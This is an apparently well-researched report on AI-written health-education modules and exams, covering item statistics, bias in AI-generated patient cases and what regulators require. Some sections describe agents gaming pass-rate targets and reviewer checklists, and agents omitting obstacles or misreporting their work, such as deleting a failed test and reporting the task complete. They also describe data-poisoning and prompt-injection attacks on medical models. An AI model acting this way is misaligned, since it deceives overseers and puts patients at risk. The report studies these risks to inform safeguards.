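The question's discrimination reaches 0.20, the usual minimum, when about two-thirds of candidates have learned the error. A national pretest should therefore catch a wrong answer key if only a few schools teach the error. The pretest becomes unreliable if most schools use the same module, or if their separate modules come from models that make the same mistake.

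An external exam with the correct key protects patients better, because students who learned the error lose a mark. To catch the error, its writers need a source independent of the teaching, which hiring a different organisation doesn't guarantee. Outside writers may teach at the same schools, use the same textbooks or start from drafts by the same model. A writer who takes the key directly from the current resuscitation guideline, without seeing the module, provides a much better check.

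### Exams with few candidates

Schools rarely pretest their exam questions. *Trusting Your Test Results*, a guide for medical educators, recommends doing so, but Song and Weber list limited faculty time, uneven training in assessment and tight budgets among the common obstacles.

Small classes also make the statistics unstable. The table shows the range in which each figure would fall 95% of the time for a question with a true facility of 0.70 and true discrimination of 0.30. The ranges are based on 85% of high scorers and 55% of low scorers choosing the correct answer.

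| Candidates | High and low scorers compared | Facility | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 in each group | 0.58 to 0.82 | 0.00 to 0.60 |
| 200 | 54 in each group | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.14 to 0.46 |
| 905 | 244 in each group | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The last row matches the average number of candidates in NCSBN's 2025 pretest for registered nurses. With 60 students, a good question could easily look useless or excellent. Some specialist exams have fewer than 50 candidates a year.

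A school can't safely apply exam statistics from one class to another. NBME's *CAS IA Detail Report*, which gives schools the results of their customised exams, warns against generalising from one group of students to others, even within the same school.

An obvious mistake would still show up in a small class that had learned the right treatment. If only 11 of 60 students chose the antihistamine and most of the rest chose adrenaline, a teacher who looked at the answers would probably notice. The bigger problem is that all 60 students usually take the same module, so if it contains the error, there is no correctly taught group whose answers would differ from the key.

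### Can language models stand in for candidates?

Pretesting costs money, takes time and exposes new questions to people who might share them. A school or exam body could avoid all three problems if language models answered new questions the way candidates do.

García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) tested how closely the difficulty of exam questions for models matches their difficulty for people, using Spain's January 2026 exams for entry to specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models answered the questions in 12 configurations, which varied the prompt and, for GPT-5.2, the reasoning effort. For each question, the researchers compared the share of correct answers among the models with the share among human candidates.

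Across 828 questions, the correlation between difficulty for the models and difficulty for people was 0.40, so the models gave only a rough idea of what people would find hard. One reason is that all 12 configurations answered the same 668 questions (80.7%) correctly, so their results can't be used to rank those questions by difficulty. Newer models would probably answer even more of the 828 correctly.

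Ability was only part of the explanation. When García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón simulated candidates who were like humans but uniformly stronger, the expected correlation was 0.63. Apparently, different things are difficult for the models than for human candidates. When the models made mistakes, they also chose the wrong answer most popular with humans no more often than its plausibility would predict, so a teacher would learn little about students' misconceptions from the models' answers.

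The models in that study answered without playing a role, but asking models to imitate weaker candidates doesn't reliably help. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 20 models told to act as low-, average- or high-ability candidates. The models' results did not consistently match their assigned roles, and the most capable models had particular trouble performing below their actual ability.

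Xiong and colleagues had more success asking models to judge difficulty. They used 667 retired USMLE questions and 528 from the exam that certifies American physician assistants. Models compared pairs of questions and said which was harder, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a single ranking. If two questions have difficulty scores a and b, the formula assumes that:

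Chance of choosing the first as harder = a / (a + b)

If two questions have scores of 3 and 1, the model should choose the first 75% of the time. The best combination of these judgements with other information correlated with actual difficulty at 0.447 for the USMLE and 0.494 for the other exam. The best system in a 2024 competition using the same USMLE questions reached 0.25. Adding the answers of 13 models acting as candidates made little difference.

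These predictions could help an exam body estimate difficulty with fewer pretest candidates, but they are too weak to replace them. They also don't estimate discrimination.

Describing each simulated student in more detail can produce much better results, at least in school mathematics. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, used 15 fraction-subtraction questions that 536 middle-school students had answered. They identified five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, and told the models which of these each simulated student had mastered, with 32 combinations possible.

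For the best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, the correlation with real difficulty rose from 0.24 without these descriptions to 0.86 when every combination was equally likely, and to 0.90 when the mix of combinations matched the real students. However, Zhou and colleagues estimated that mix from the students' own answers, which a simulation is supposed to make unnecessary. Clinical knowledge is also much harder to divide into a short list of skills.

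Even a very good simulation would need to include the false belief to predict how the faulty anaphylaxis question would perform. A researcher could tell the model that a student had learned to give an antihistamine first, but would first have to find the error in the module. Without that instruction, a capable model would probably choose adrenaline. Its disagreement with the key would be a good reason to check the question, but would predict students' answers poorly.

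## Could an AI system skew the content systematically?

The mistakes described so far could occur anywhere in a module or exam. An AI system could also make many small choices that skew the content in the same direction, so that students keep seeing the same kind of patient or never practise a particular kind of skill.

The clearest evidence of systematic skew comes from patient cases. In a 2026 study of 36,000 AI-written cases, two models got the racial mix of patients badly wrong for most of the conditions tested. There is less evidence about agents with badly chosen goals, although coding agents sometimes hide unfinished work. Tampering with a model's training data has worked in experiments, but none of the studies described here reports a case in health education. Ordinary mistakes probably do more harm than any of these problems.

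### Errors that add up

Scattered errors partly cancel out. Suppose 20 faulty questions each move a candidate's score by one mark, up or down at random. The typical total effect is:

√20 = 4.5 marks

If 20 questions all push a candidate's score down, the candidate loses 20 marks. That might happen to a British graduate if the questions assumed American guidelines.

A student who reads a wrong dose in one lecture may see the right one in the next. But if a course has 40 patient cases and none of the patients is over 70, nothing in the course will correct the impression the cases leave.

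A skew of this kind can have at least three causes:

| Cause | How it might look in the anaphylaxis module | Did anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited bias | Every patient is a young adult | No |
| Badly chosen goal | The agent drops auto-injector training because the written exam doesn't test it | Someone chose the goal but did not want this result |
| Tampering | Someone alters the agent's copy of the guideline so that antihistamines come first | Yes |

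### Patients who fit the stereotype

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, asked two models to write cases about 18 medical conditions. They used ten versions of the prompt and ran each one 100 times:

18 × 10 × 100 × 2 = 36,000 cases

The models were OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The prompts specified American patients, and the researchers compared the patients in the cases with published US figures for each disease. For example, if 60% of the HIV cases had Black patients and the real share was 40%, the error was +20 percentage points. They treated errors of more than 20 points in either direction as significant.

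| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error for Black patients | +15 points | +44 points | +31 points |
| Conditions with a significant error for race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with a significant error for gender | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The GPT-4 figures come from a 2024 study by Zack and colleagues, and Docking and colleagues did not rerun GPT-4 alongside the newer models. The comparison therefore can't prove that the problem got worse, but it gives no sign that better reasoning solved it. The two reasoning models date from early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

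Both models tended to exaggerate the share of whichever gender was already in the majority. If 60% of the people with a disease are women, and a model always picks the most typical patient, a 20-case module would have 20 women instead of about 12. Each case would be medically plausible, so a reviewer would miss the problem by reading them one at a time but could find it quickly by counting the women and men.

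DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gives a clue to the cause. In a random sample of 20 cases, the model sometimes justified its choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in", without citing actual figures. It seems to have chosen a typical patient each time, which doesn't produce a realistic mix. Teachers may well do the same when they write cases. Docking and colleagues compared the models with disease statistics, not with human authors, so their study can't show whether the models' cases are more skewed than those written by people.

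The skew could affect both learning and exam scores. The models wrote too many Black patients for several conditions, including sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. If nearly every sarcoidosis case in a course has a Black patient, students may use race as a shortcut to the diagnosis. They would do well on exam questions that follow the same pattern, but might be slower to consider the disease in a White patient. This is an inference, since Docking and colleagues list the effect on clinical decisions as a subject for future research.

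### Missing ages and unequal treatment

AI-generated patients can also be unrepresentative in age. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2025) examined UK patients generated for medical teaching by two older OpenAI models, 250 from each. Both groups differed from the 2021 census for England and Wales in age, sex and ethnicity, and very young and older people were missing. The results for sex and ethnicity are less certain than those for age, because the researchers inferred them from the patients' names, whereas the models' output included age. A student taught with these patients would get little practice with children and frail older people, whose symptoms and drug doses often differ from those of other patients.

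Bias can also affect the treatments a model recommends. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. An exam question based on that suggestion could mark undertreatment as correct. The bias also varied by model. Baichuan was more likely than Qwen or Ernie to leave ethnic minorities out of teaching cases, so a school that changed models might replace one bias with another.

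Few researchers check AI-written teaching materials for systematic bias. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies of AI-written cases, questions and simulations. Of the 62 that evaluated the material, only eight looked at bias. One of these eight found that simulations about older patients included few Indigenous people and little about social circumstances, and were mostly set in hospitals and primary care offices.

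The remedies look promising but incomplete. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports encouraging results from better prompts and bias-reducing algorithms. But in one study that Zouakia and colleagues describe, letting the model write its own prompts changed the ethnic mix of the patients without bringing it closer to real disease figures. Docking and colleagues suggest giving the model the real proportions, or showing it the cases it has already written so that it varies the next ones.

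### One country's guidelines and the commonest diseases

A model may also treat one country's practice as normal everywhere, as ChatGPT did with some questions from Peru's licensing exam. This skews the content systematically, rather than causing scattered errors, if the model uses the same country's guidelines whenever the prompt doesn't specify a country.

Schools could reduce this risk by supplying local guidelines, but researchers have seldom tested that. In 59 of the 72 studies in Zouakia and colleagues' review, researchers gave the model only a prompt, and in only seven did they supply textbook chapters or guidelines. Several studies found that the generated material needed adapting to the local curriculum.

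Common diseases can crowd out rare ones in the same way. Zouakia and colleagues describe a comparison of 13 models that wrote questions on urology, in which every model overused some key concepts or left others out. Suppose a model with no blueprint chooses a rare but treatable emergency for one question in 200. The chance that a 100-question exam leaves it out is:

0.995¹⁰⁰ = 0.61, or 61%

Most exams should concentrate on common conditions, so some imbalance is sensible. The danger is leaving out rare conditions that kill quickly if a new practitioner doesn't recognise them. A blueprint helps only if it names these conditions, because questions on heart attacks and asthma could otherwise fill a broad category such as emergencies.

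### A goal that rewards the wrong teaching

An agent can also skew a module by following instructions. A school might plausibly tell it to raise the pass rate on the written exam, because American nursing boards look at NCLEX pass rates when they review a programme.

The module has ten hours to fill. Each hour on drug facts adds 2 marks to the average score, while each hour spent practising how to teach patients to use an auto-injector adds 0.5. The agent compares two plans:

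Six hours on drugs, four on auto-injectors = (6 × 2) + (4 × 0.5) = 14 marks

Ten hours on drugs = 10 × 2 = 20 marks

The second plan raises the pass rate, which is the school's own measure, and everything in the module is true, but students graduate without knowing how to teach a patient to use the auto-injector. An agent could also leave out the auto-injector session by accident, as in the earlier example of the missing competency. Here it has an incentive to remove the session to raise the pass rate, and that incentive would apply to every module it wrote.

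If the agent also writes the exam, it can raise the pass rate more simply by asking easier questions. AI-written material already tends to be easy, even without a pass-rate target. Eight of the studies in Zouakia and colleagues' review reported simple questions that tested recall or did not challenge students enough.

Human teachers are under the same pressure, and critics of the USMLE complained about its influence on medical schools long before chatbots. But a lecturer who has seen patients struggle with an auto-injector may keep the session even if it lowers the pass rate, while an agent may drop it unless its instructions mention the skill.

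A reviewer's checklist can create a similar problem. If it requires a matching exam question for each outcome, the agent can satisfy it by removing the outcomes that are hard to test. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentary on one of OpenAI's newest models, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is a reason to be cautious about using a second model to score an agent's modules.

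Student ratings could also mislead an agent. Zouakia and colleagues describe a pharmacy study in which students' satisfaction with AI-written simulations did not match experts' judgements of their accuracy and safety. An agent rewarded for student satisfaction might therefore make the simulations more vivid but leave a dangerous dose uncorrected.

This is partly conjecture, because none of the studies described here gave an agent a pass-rate target and then measured what it chose to teach.

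### Obstacles that the agent leaves out of its report

Suppose a course leader asks the agent for a module based on the national anaphylaxis guideline, but the page won't load when the agent tries to open it. The agent could stop and tell the course leader, or it could write the module from what it learned in training and present it as finished. In the second case, the course leader would have no reason to suspect that the agent had never read the guideline.

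AI companies have measured similar behaviour in other work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the November 2026 release notes for two models, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. But Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the models did about as well as their predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour that the developers don't want.

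*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often agents misreport their work in real use. Zhang and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of 8,600 sessions with coding agents. In one, an agent converting a set of software tests to a new format deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete with a green tick.

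A curriculum agent could likewise delete a learning outcome for which it had no usable source, and then report full coverage of the rest.

If 2% of curriculum sessions had a problem this serious, and a school used a separate session for each of 30 modules, the chance of at least one bad module would be:

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45, or 45%

Nobody appears to have measured the rate for curriculum work, so it could be much higher or lower. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a module written without the guideline it should follow may look normal.

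These omissions might also be systematic. Agents can usually open free web pages more easily than documents behind a login. If they skip inaccessible documents without reporting it, their modules will rely more on free guidelines, which may be older or from another country.

### Tampering with medical data

The third possible cause is that someone deliberately puts false medical information into the text that a model learns from, or into the documents that an agent reads while it works.

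*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) simulated tampering by adding medical misinformation to a popular training dataset. Even a small amount made models trained on the data more likely to produce harmful medical statements, yet these models did as well as untampered ones on the standard benchmarks for medical AI. A school that chose a model by its benchmark scores would not have detected the tampering.

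A benchmark can miss such damage because it samples a few thousand questions from all of medicine. A model could be wrong about one drug and still get nearly every question right. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reported a similar result when researchers altered a model directly. The model repeated the false facts, but its performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same.

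Alber and colleagues also tested a defence. Their software compared the medical claims in a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and the diseases it treats. The software caught about 92% of the harmful content. This check is more independent than asking another language model, because the graph's contents stay fixed and don't depend on how a model was trained.

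The method would be better at catching false links between drugs and conditions than mistakes in the order of treatment. A graph could flag a claim that an antifungal cream treats anaphylaxis, but it might miss a module that tells students to give antihistamines before epinephrine, because both drugs are used to treat allergic reactions.

The documents an agent reads are a second possible target. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) found that planted text changed models' medical advice in 94.4% of simulated trials, though the trials tested advice to patients, not teaching. If an agent writes modules from a shared folder, anyone who can edit that folder could plant text that skews them.

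### How likely is each cause?

Inherited bias is the most likely of the three and is probably already present in some courses. It can occur without anyone making an unusual mistake, and researchers have found it in models from several companies in the United States and China. Badly chosen goals could plausibly skew content wherever a school gives an agent a numerical target and little supervision, but the direct evidence for this comes from software.

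Tampering seems much less likely. Zouakia and colleagues do not mention it in their review, although the studies they cover tested the quality of AI drafts and were not designed to detect sabotage. A curriculum would also be a slow and unreliable way to hurt patients, because the false advice would have to survive review, stay in students' memories for years, and get past colleagues and hospital protocols. A company that wanted doctors to prefer its drug would have a stronger motive and could be more patient, but it has legal ways to promote its products.

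False medical text can enter a model's training data without an attacker. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team simulated the tampering, told NYU Langone, a hospital system, that language models rely heavily on unverified training data, which leaves them open to low-quality and inaccurate information. An honest mistake, such as the wrong treatment order for anaphylaxis, could reach a model this way.

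### The case for worrying more about ordinary mistakes

Ordinary mistakes are much more common. The problems that Zouakia and colleagues list include wrong treatments, inappropriate tests, incomplete patient histories and questions with several right answers. In one older study in their review, 20% of the AI-written questions did not meet the standard for medical accuracy.

A rough comparison shows how much frequency matters. Imagine 1,000 schools that each use 1,000 AI-written questions a year, of which 1% are still wrong after review:

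1,000 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 ordinary errors a year

Now suppose that someone manages to tamper with a model that all the schools use, and adds ten errors at each school. That would also make 10,000 errors. But if it happened once a century, the average would be:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 errors a year

The figures in this example are invented. An error introduced by tampering could be more dangerous than a typical one because someone would have chosen it to do harm, and harder to find because every school would have it. Even so, tampering would have to be far more frequent or far more harmful than in this example to do as much damage as everyday mistakes.

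Bias is a stronger candidate for the main risk because it is also common. However, most biased cases still have the right diagnosis and treatment, so a student can learn correct medicine from each of them, whereas a wrong dose could injure the first patient who receives it.

Frequency also affects how a school should use its reviewers' time. If a clinician compares every answer key with an accurate copy of the current guideline, they will find a wrong treatment whether it came from a careless draft, a document that was never opened, or an attacker. But the same clinician could approve all 20 cases in a module without noticing that every patient was a woman.

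## What do regulators and accreditors require?

Schools largely decide for themselves whether a clinician checks every answer key against the guideline. The health regulators described here have not banned AI-written teaching materials or exams, and none of their texts on AI requires a school to measure how many errors its reviewers miss.

Most of what regulators and accreditors have published on AI is advice, much of it about students who use AI. Two texts have more direct wording for teachers. Britain's pharmacy regulator expects assessments that use AI to be "valid and reliable", and American nursing boards have adopted model rules under which AI may "supplement, not replace" human decisions. Older duties that apply regardless of who wrote the material may matter more, because a school can lose its approval for breaching them.

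Regulators may also learn of a fault late. In a case that did not involve AI, a British exam body gave 283 doctors the wrong result in 2023 and took almost 18 months to announce the mistake.

### Six British regulators agree on principles

In February 2026 six British regulators published a joint statement, *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in health and care professional education*. The signatories are the General Chiropractic Council, the General Optical Council, the General Osteopathic Council, the General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) and the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons. The HCPC regulates paramedics, physiotherapists and several other professions. The regulators of doctors, nurses and dentists did not sign.

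The chiropractors' regulator seems to have joined the statement late. HCPC (2026) listed only the other five regulators when it announced the statement on 9 February, but the General Osteopathic Council's *Joint statement on use of AI in health and care professional education* lists all six.

The statement is advisory. Its signatories believe that the schools they oversee "should consider" the principles, and they would welcome seeing how schools have done so. One aim is consistency, since many universities run courses for several professions. The General Chiropractic Council's *GCC issues joint statement on use of Artificial Intelligence* says the statement should reduce duplication and conflicting approaches between regulators.

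Two of the principles apply fairly well to AI as an author. Staff should say where and how they use AI, and staff and students should learn to identify biased, inaccurate or misleading AI output. A course leader who followed the first would tell colleagues that an agent had written the anaphylaxis module, which might prompt someone to check it.

Under the principle on assessment, schools should keep their methods reliable and valid "with the increased accessibility of AI for learners", so the concern is students who get a chatbot to do their coursework, not schools that use one to write assessments. A school could respond by replacing essays with a supervised multiple-choice exam written by a chatbot.

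### Pharmacy schools get more direct questions

The pharmacy regulator, GPhC, published its own advice two months later. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy education and training* (2026) applies to accredited courses for pharmacists and pharmacy technicians, and to the training of support staff. It is still advice, but GPhC will use it when deciding whether courses meet its existing standards.

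The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) expects any assessment method that uses AI to be "valid and reliable". This covers tests written by AI as well as tests on which students might use AI to cheat. The GPhC also expects providers to be able to show how they protect the integrity of learning outcomes when AI is involved.

The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) lists 11 questions for course providers to consider, including when and how staff receive training in AI, "especially in relation to curriculum design and assessment", and whether the school's assessment strategy clearly sets out its use of AI. None of the 11 is about how many AI-written assessment questions were found to have the wrong answer.

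Suppose a pharmacy school uses the faulty anaphylaxis module. It has an AI policy and trained staff, and its assessment strategy openly describes the agent that drafts the exams. The school could answer every question on the list honestly and well. Its exam might also be reliable, meaning that it ranks students consistently. But the exam would not be a valid test of how to treat anaphylaxis, and the school wouldn't know that unless it found the error in the module.

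The GPhC comes closest to addressing this by expecting staff and students to develop the skill to identify AI-generated information that is "clinically inaccurate and/or harmful". A school can meet that expectation by running a training session. To measure whether the session worked, the school would need something like a seeded-error audit, which tests whether people catch errors planted in the material. The GPhC does not ask for this in its advice.

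### Older duties for medical schools

The General Medical Council (GMC) does not appear to have published a position on AI-written teaching or exams. It could still object to a bad module, because the Medical Act 1983 requires it to "secure that the instruction given is sufficient" for candidates to gain the knowledge they need, according to the GMC's *Medical Licensing Assessment (MLA) Applied knowledge test (AKT)* (2024). A module that teaches antihistamines as the first treatment fails that requirement whether a person or an AI wrote it.

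The GMC also sets binding requirements for the knowledge test in the Medical Licensing Assessment. Each medical school is responsible for meeting them, even though the Medical Schools Council supplies the papers centrally. If the central question writers began using AI, every school would be responsible for whether the test still met the requirements, including schools that had no part in the decision.

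For example, in June 2024 the GMC found that the arrangements at UCL Medical School in London met its requirements. UCL uses the shared national exam, which has two papers, each with 100 questions and a two-hour time limit. The passing standard is the level expected of a doctor in the first week of work. About 92% of students passed in the first round of pilots.

The GMC based its findings on written evidence from UCL and the Medical Schools Council, and could call on independent advisers where it needed expertise. This kind of review can establish that an exam has a sensible design and a fair way of setting the pass mark, but it is a poor way to find one wrong answer in the key to 200 questions.

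The GMC recommended a wider range of perspectives in the groups that run the exam, so that they better reflect everyone with a stake in it. This could help with shared errors, because someone from outside the medical schools might question a belief that most of the teachers hold. The benefit would depend on who joined, since a patient representative is unlikely to know the order of anaphylaxis drugs.

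Schools must also report changes to the test in later submissions. The GMC's examples include new assessment strategies, different venues and revised instructions for invigilators. It is unclear whether schools must report that AI has started drafting the questions. A cautious school would report it, because the change affects the medical content and not just how the exam is run.

The GMC has been more explicit about AI in medical practice. Patient Safety Learning (2026) quotes GMC guidance that doctors "are responsible for the decisions they take when using new technologies like AI". By analogy, a doctor who approves an exam question drafted by a chatbot should be responsible for it. But the guidance is about treating patients, and the GMC does not appear to have extended it to exam writing.

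### Nursing and dental schools in Britain

The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) has a similar legal duty to set education standards. Under its *Standards for pre-registration nursing programmes* (2023), the NMC checks that a programme meets those standards before the programme can run, and monitors risks to quality afterwards. A school could gain approval with material that people wrote and later ask an agent to rewrite the lecture notes. The standards would still apply to the new notes, but the initial approval would not be evidence that they are accurate.

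The NMC's recent work on AI has focused on the workplace. Its annual survey of nurses and midwives included questions about technology for the first time, covering how they use AI and how confident they are about its future role in care. The NMC's *Survey of nursing and midwifery workforce seeks views on AI and workplaces* (2026) describes plans to use the results to inform policy, so the survey may eventually influence what schools teach about AI, although it will not show how much of their teaching material AI has written.

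The General Dental Council published new standards for dental schools in September 2025, the first comprehensive update in ten years, and they apply from the academic year 2026/27 (GDC, 2025). Four of the 22 requirements are for organisations that run an exam but do not teach.

An organisation of that kind has to complete a submission form, and the GDC requires it to include a blueprint or map that links the exam to the GDC's official learning outcomes, and a chart of the staff who deliver parts of the assessment, with their roles. The form's 15 general questions do not mention AI, so a provider could list its human staff and leave out any software that drafted the exam.

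Mapping exam questions to the General Dental Council's (GDC) outcomes still helps catch AI errors because the GDC wrote the outcomes. If an agent has to check its exam against the GDC's list instead of its own, a missing skill should show up as an outcome with no questions. This check is weaker if the agent also does the mapping, since it could list a question under an outcome that the question does not test.

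The GDC has also joined other regulators in pledging to create "high-level principles" for AI in healthcare, according to a news item in *Dental regulation, standards and fitness to practise*. The pledge is about care and may or may not lead to anything on education.

### Schools write their own principles

The Council of Deans of Health represents more than 100 British nursing, midwifery and allied health faculties, which together teach over 200,000 students. Without waiting for detailed rules, it has set out eight principles for generative AI, which it describes as "guiding, not mandatory" (Council of Deans of Health, 2026). It discussed them with the Nursing and Midwifery Council, the Health and Care Professions Council and the General Osteopathic Council.

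The strongest principle is that human oversight is "essential" in any use of AI in healthcare education. Another is that academics, like students, should give details of their sources when they use generative AI. If a lecturer did this for the anaphylaxis module, a colleague could look up the guideline that the agent cited as its source.

The way the working group selected its themes makes the broad agreement on principles less impressive. The group compared themes from a workshop, a literature review and its research on AI tools, kept those on which the sources agreed or added to one another, and left out those on which they conflicted. This could easily have excluded harder questions, such as how much checking counts as oversight, although the report does not list the excluded themes in its text.

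The association also collected 19 examples from its members, which show that AI-written material is already in use. At Edge Hill University, AI tools helped write midwifery cases, notes for the staff who run a simulated ward, and prompts for the discussion afterwards. The Council of Deans of Health's *Principles for use of GEN AI appendix* (2026) reports that this left teachers more time to refine the cases and work on their clinical accuracy. The university is now applying lessons from the project to its assessments.

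A midwifery lecturer at Northumbria University used AI-generated text in an assessment. The lecturer searched Google for topics such as mpox and infection screening in pregnancy and chose results marked as AI-generated. Students then had to apply what they had learned to a case based on that text. Another academic confirmed that the task covered the learning outcomes at the right level, and the external moderator considered it an authentic assessment.

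Those reviewers checked whether the task would work as an assessment. The university's account describes no separate check that the AI text was medically correct, although one purpose of the exercise was to make students think critically about such text. Marks for application and analysis were higher in 2024 than in earlier versions, but a few students focused so much on the AI text's accuracy that they neglected the care plan they were supposed to write.

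In a third example, Aston University introduced 59 practice scenarios in which pharmacy students talk to an AI-powered patient. Employers who host students on placement helped review the plans and content. Aston has since extended the system to medicine and nursing, and has shared part of its pharmacy library with other users. Sharing saves work and lets more people find mistakes, but a mistake nobody finds could reach students at several universities, as in the earlier calculation with 20 schools.

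### American nursing boards adopt model rules

NCSBN maintains a Model Act and Model Rules, which are templates for state nursing law. They have no legal force until a state adopts them, and states can change the wording. According to NCSBN (2026), its delegates adopted new versions in August 2026, the first revision since 2021.

The proposal that went to the delegates included AI because nursing schools were already using it and experts had advised on what educators should consider. Under the proposed Act, a school may use AI "to supplement teaching and evaluation methods", within limits set by the state board. The proposed rules also require schools to have policies on responsible use that cover privacy, fairness, transparency, accountability and the faculty's duty of oversight. They further require that AI "may supplement, not replace, human decision making".

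This is the clearest requirement for faculty oversight in the texts described here, but NCSBN leaves its meaning open and the rules set no minimum amount of review. If an agent writes a 200-question exam and a lecturer approves it after reading ten questions, a person has made the final decision. Each board would decide whether AI has replaced that person's judgement on the other 190.

The same chapter has far more detailed rules for simulation, such as practice on a manikin:

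| | Simulation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | At most half of clinical hours, or a quarter in programmes with under 600 hours of direct care | No numerical limit |
| Staff | A certified manager, and faculty with training in simulation | Faculty oversight, as the school's policy defines it |
| Facilities | An accredited or endorsed centre | No equivalent |
| Evaluation | Faculty and students evaluate it continually | No equivalent |
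| Reporting | The school describes its use in an annual report | No equivalent |

Simulation gets more attention partly because boards have had years to study it and because it replaces time with real patients, while AI drafting replaces some of a teacher's preparation. A more demanding AI rule could still resemble the rules for simulation. For example, an annual report on AI use would let a board find out which of its schools had adopted the same AI-written module.

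Under the simulation rules, screen-based simulation can add to a student's education but cannot substitute for direct care. A chatbot patient on a laptop would presumably count as screen-based, so hours spent with one would not reduce the time students must spend with real patients. That helps limit the harm from a badly written scenario.

A school that wanted an agent to write an entire programme might have to use another part of the rules, on innovative approaches. To qualify, a school needs full approval and two years without substantiated complaints or regulatory violations. It must give the board a plan, a rationale and a timeline, and the approach must not compromise the quality of education. NCSBN does not specify whether AI drafting counts as an innovative approach, but a board that wanted to examine it closely could probably argue that it does.

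### What would trigger an inspection?

Under the NCSBN model, a board may make an extra visit if it sees warning signs such as falling NCLEX pass rates, rapid turnover of staff or administrators, or complaints from students, faculty or clinical sites.

The anaphylaxis error would probably cause none of them at first. Students who learned it would have no reason to complain, and one lost mark would hardly change the school's pass rate. A hospital supervisor who saw a student reach for the antihistamine could give the most useful warning, but might correct the student on the spot and not think to report it to the board, especially since practising clinicians make the same mistake.

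The model rules provide for additional oversight during a programme's first six years. This may include progress reports every six months on leadership, staffing, enrolment and exam results. An established school that replaced half of its teaching notes with AI drafts would not automatically receive this oversight, even though its content might be as new as that of a recently opened programme.

The Model Act also has a new article on emerging technologies, under which nurses are accountable for their practice and must provide competent care "even in instances of technological failure". A nurse who gave the wrong drug first would therefore get little protection from having learned to do so from an AI-written module. The article makes sense for patients, who need someone to be responsible, but it puts the duty on the person who may be least able to recognise the error.

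### Other American guidance

The National League for Nursing, an association of American nurse educators, published a vision statement on AI in September 2025. The statement is advisory, and its emphasis differs from the boards'. *NLN Publishes New Vision Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Nursing Education* (2025) encourages curricula that schools can update swiftly and "a culture of innovation that welcomes rapid change".

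Fast updates have a safety benefit. If guidance on a drug changes, students should not have to wait three years for the next curriculum review. But speed leaves people less time to check drafts, and an agent can rewrite a whole course faster than a committee can read it. A school could follow both the league and the boards by updating quickly and having a clinician approve each change, though the approvals would use up some of the time saved.

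The Liaison Committee on Medical Education, which accredits medical schools in the United States, has long required a faculty body to take responsibility for the overall design and management of the curriculum. The requirement does not mention AI, but it applies when an agent helps design the curriculum. A faculty committee could use an agent to prepare drafts and still meet the requirement, but it would be hard to argue that the committee had met it if it adopted the agent's modules without reading them.

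### Does the EU AI Act cover exam writing?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets demanding requirements, including documentation, human oversight and accuracy, for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In education, the high-risk uses are deciding who is admitted, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include writing exam questions. The nearest entry is evaluating learning outcomes. A lecturer who asks a chatbot for a question, corrects it and then marks students' answers against a fixed key is using AI to prepare the exam, while people and a simple scoring program evaluate the answers. The Act also exempts some systems that only carry out preparatory tasks. On this reading, drafting questions for a person to review probably falls outside the high-risk category.

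A reasonable counterargument is that an agent that writes an exam and its answer key has a large influence on the evaluation, because a wrong key changes a student's result just as a marking error does. This argument is strongest if nobody reviews the agent's work. It is unnecessary if the agent also marks the answers, because marking clearly counts as evaluating what students have learned.

The Act's wording also covers evaluation used to steer a student's learning. An AI-simulated patient that assesses each consultation and gives feedback might therefore be high-risk if an EU school used it, even if the result never counted towards a grade. Classification depends largely on what the developer intends the product to do, so a tool sold for creating and marking exams is easier to classify than a general chatbot that a lecturer uses for the same tasks.

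As passed, the Act required these high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education. A school or developer should check the Act's current text before relying on either date.

### How binding are the rules?

In the table, a standard is a condition that a school must meet to gain or keep approval. Advice is not binding, but a regulator may still refer to it when reviewing a course.

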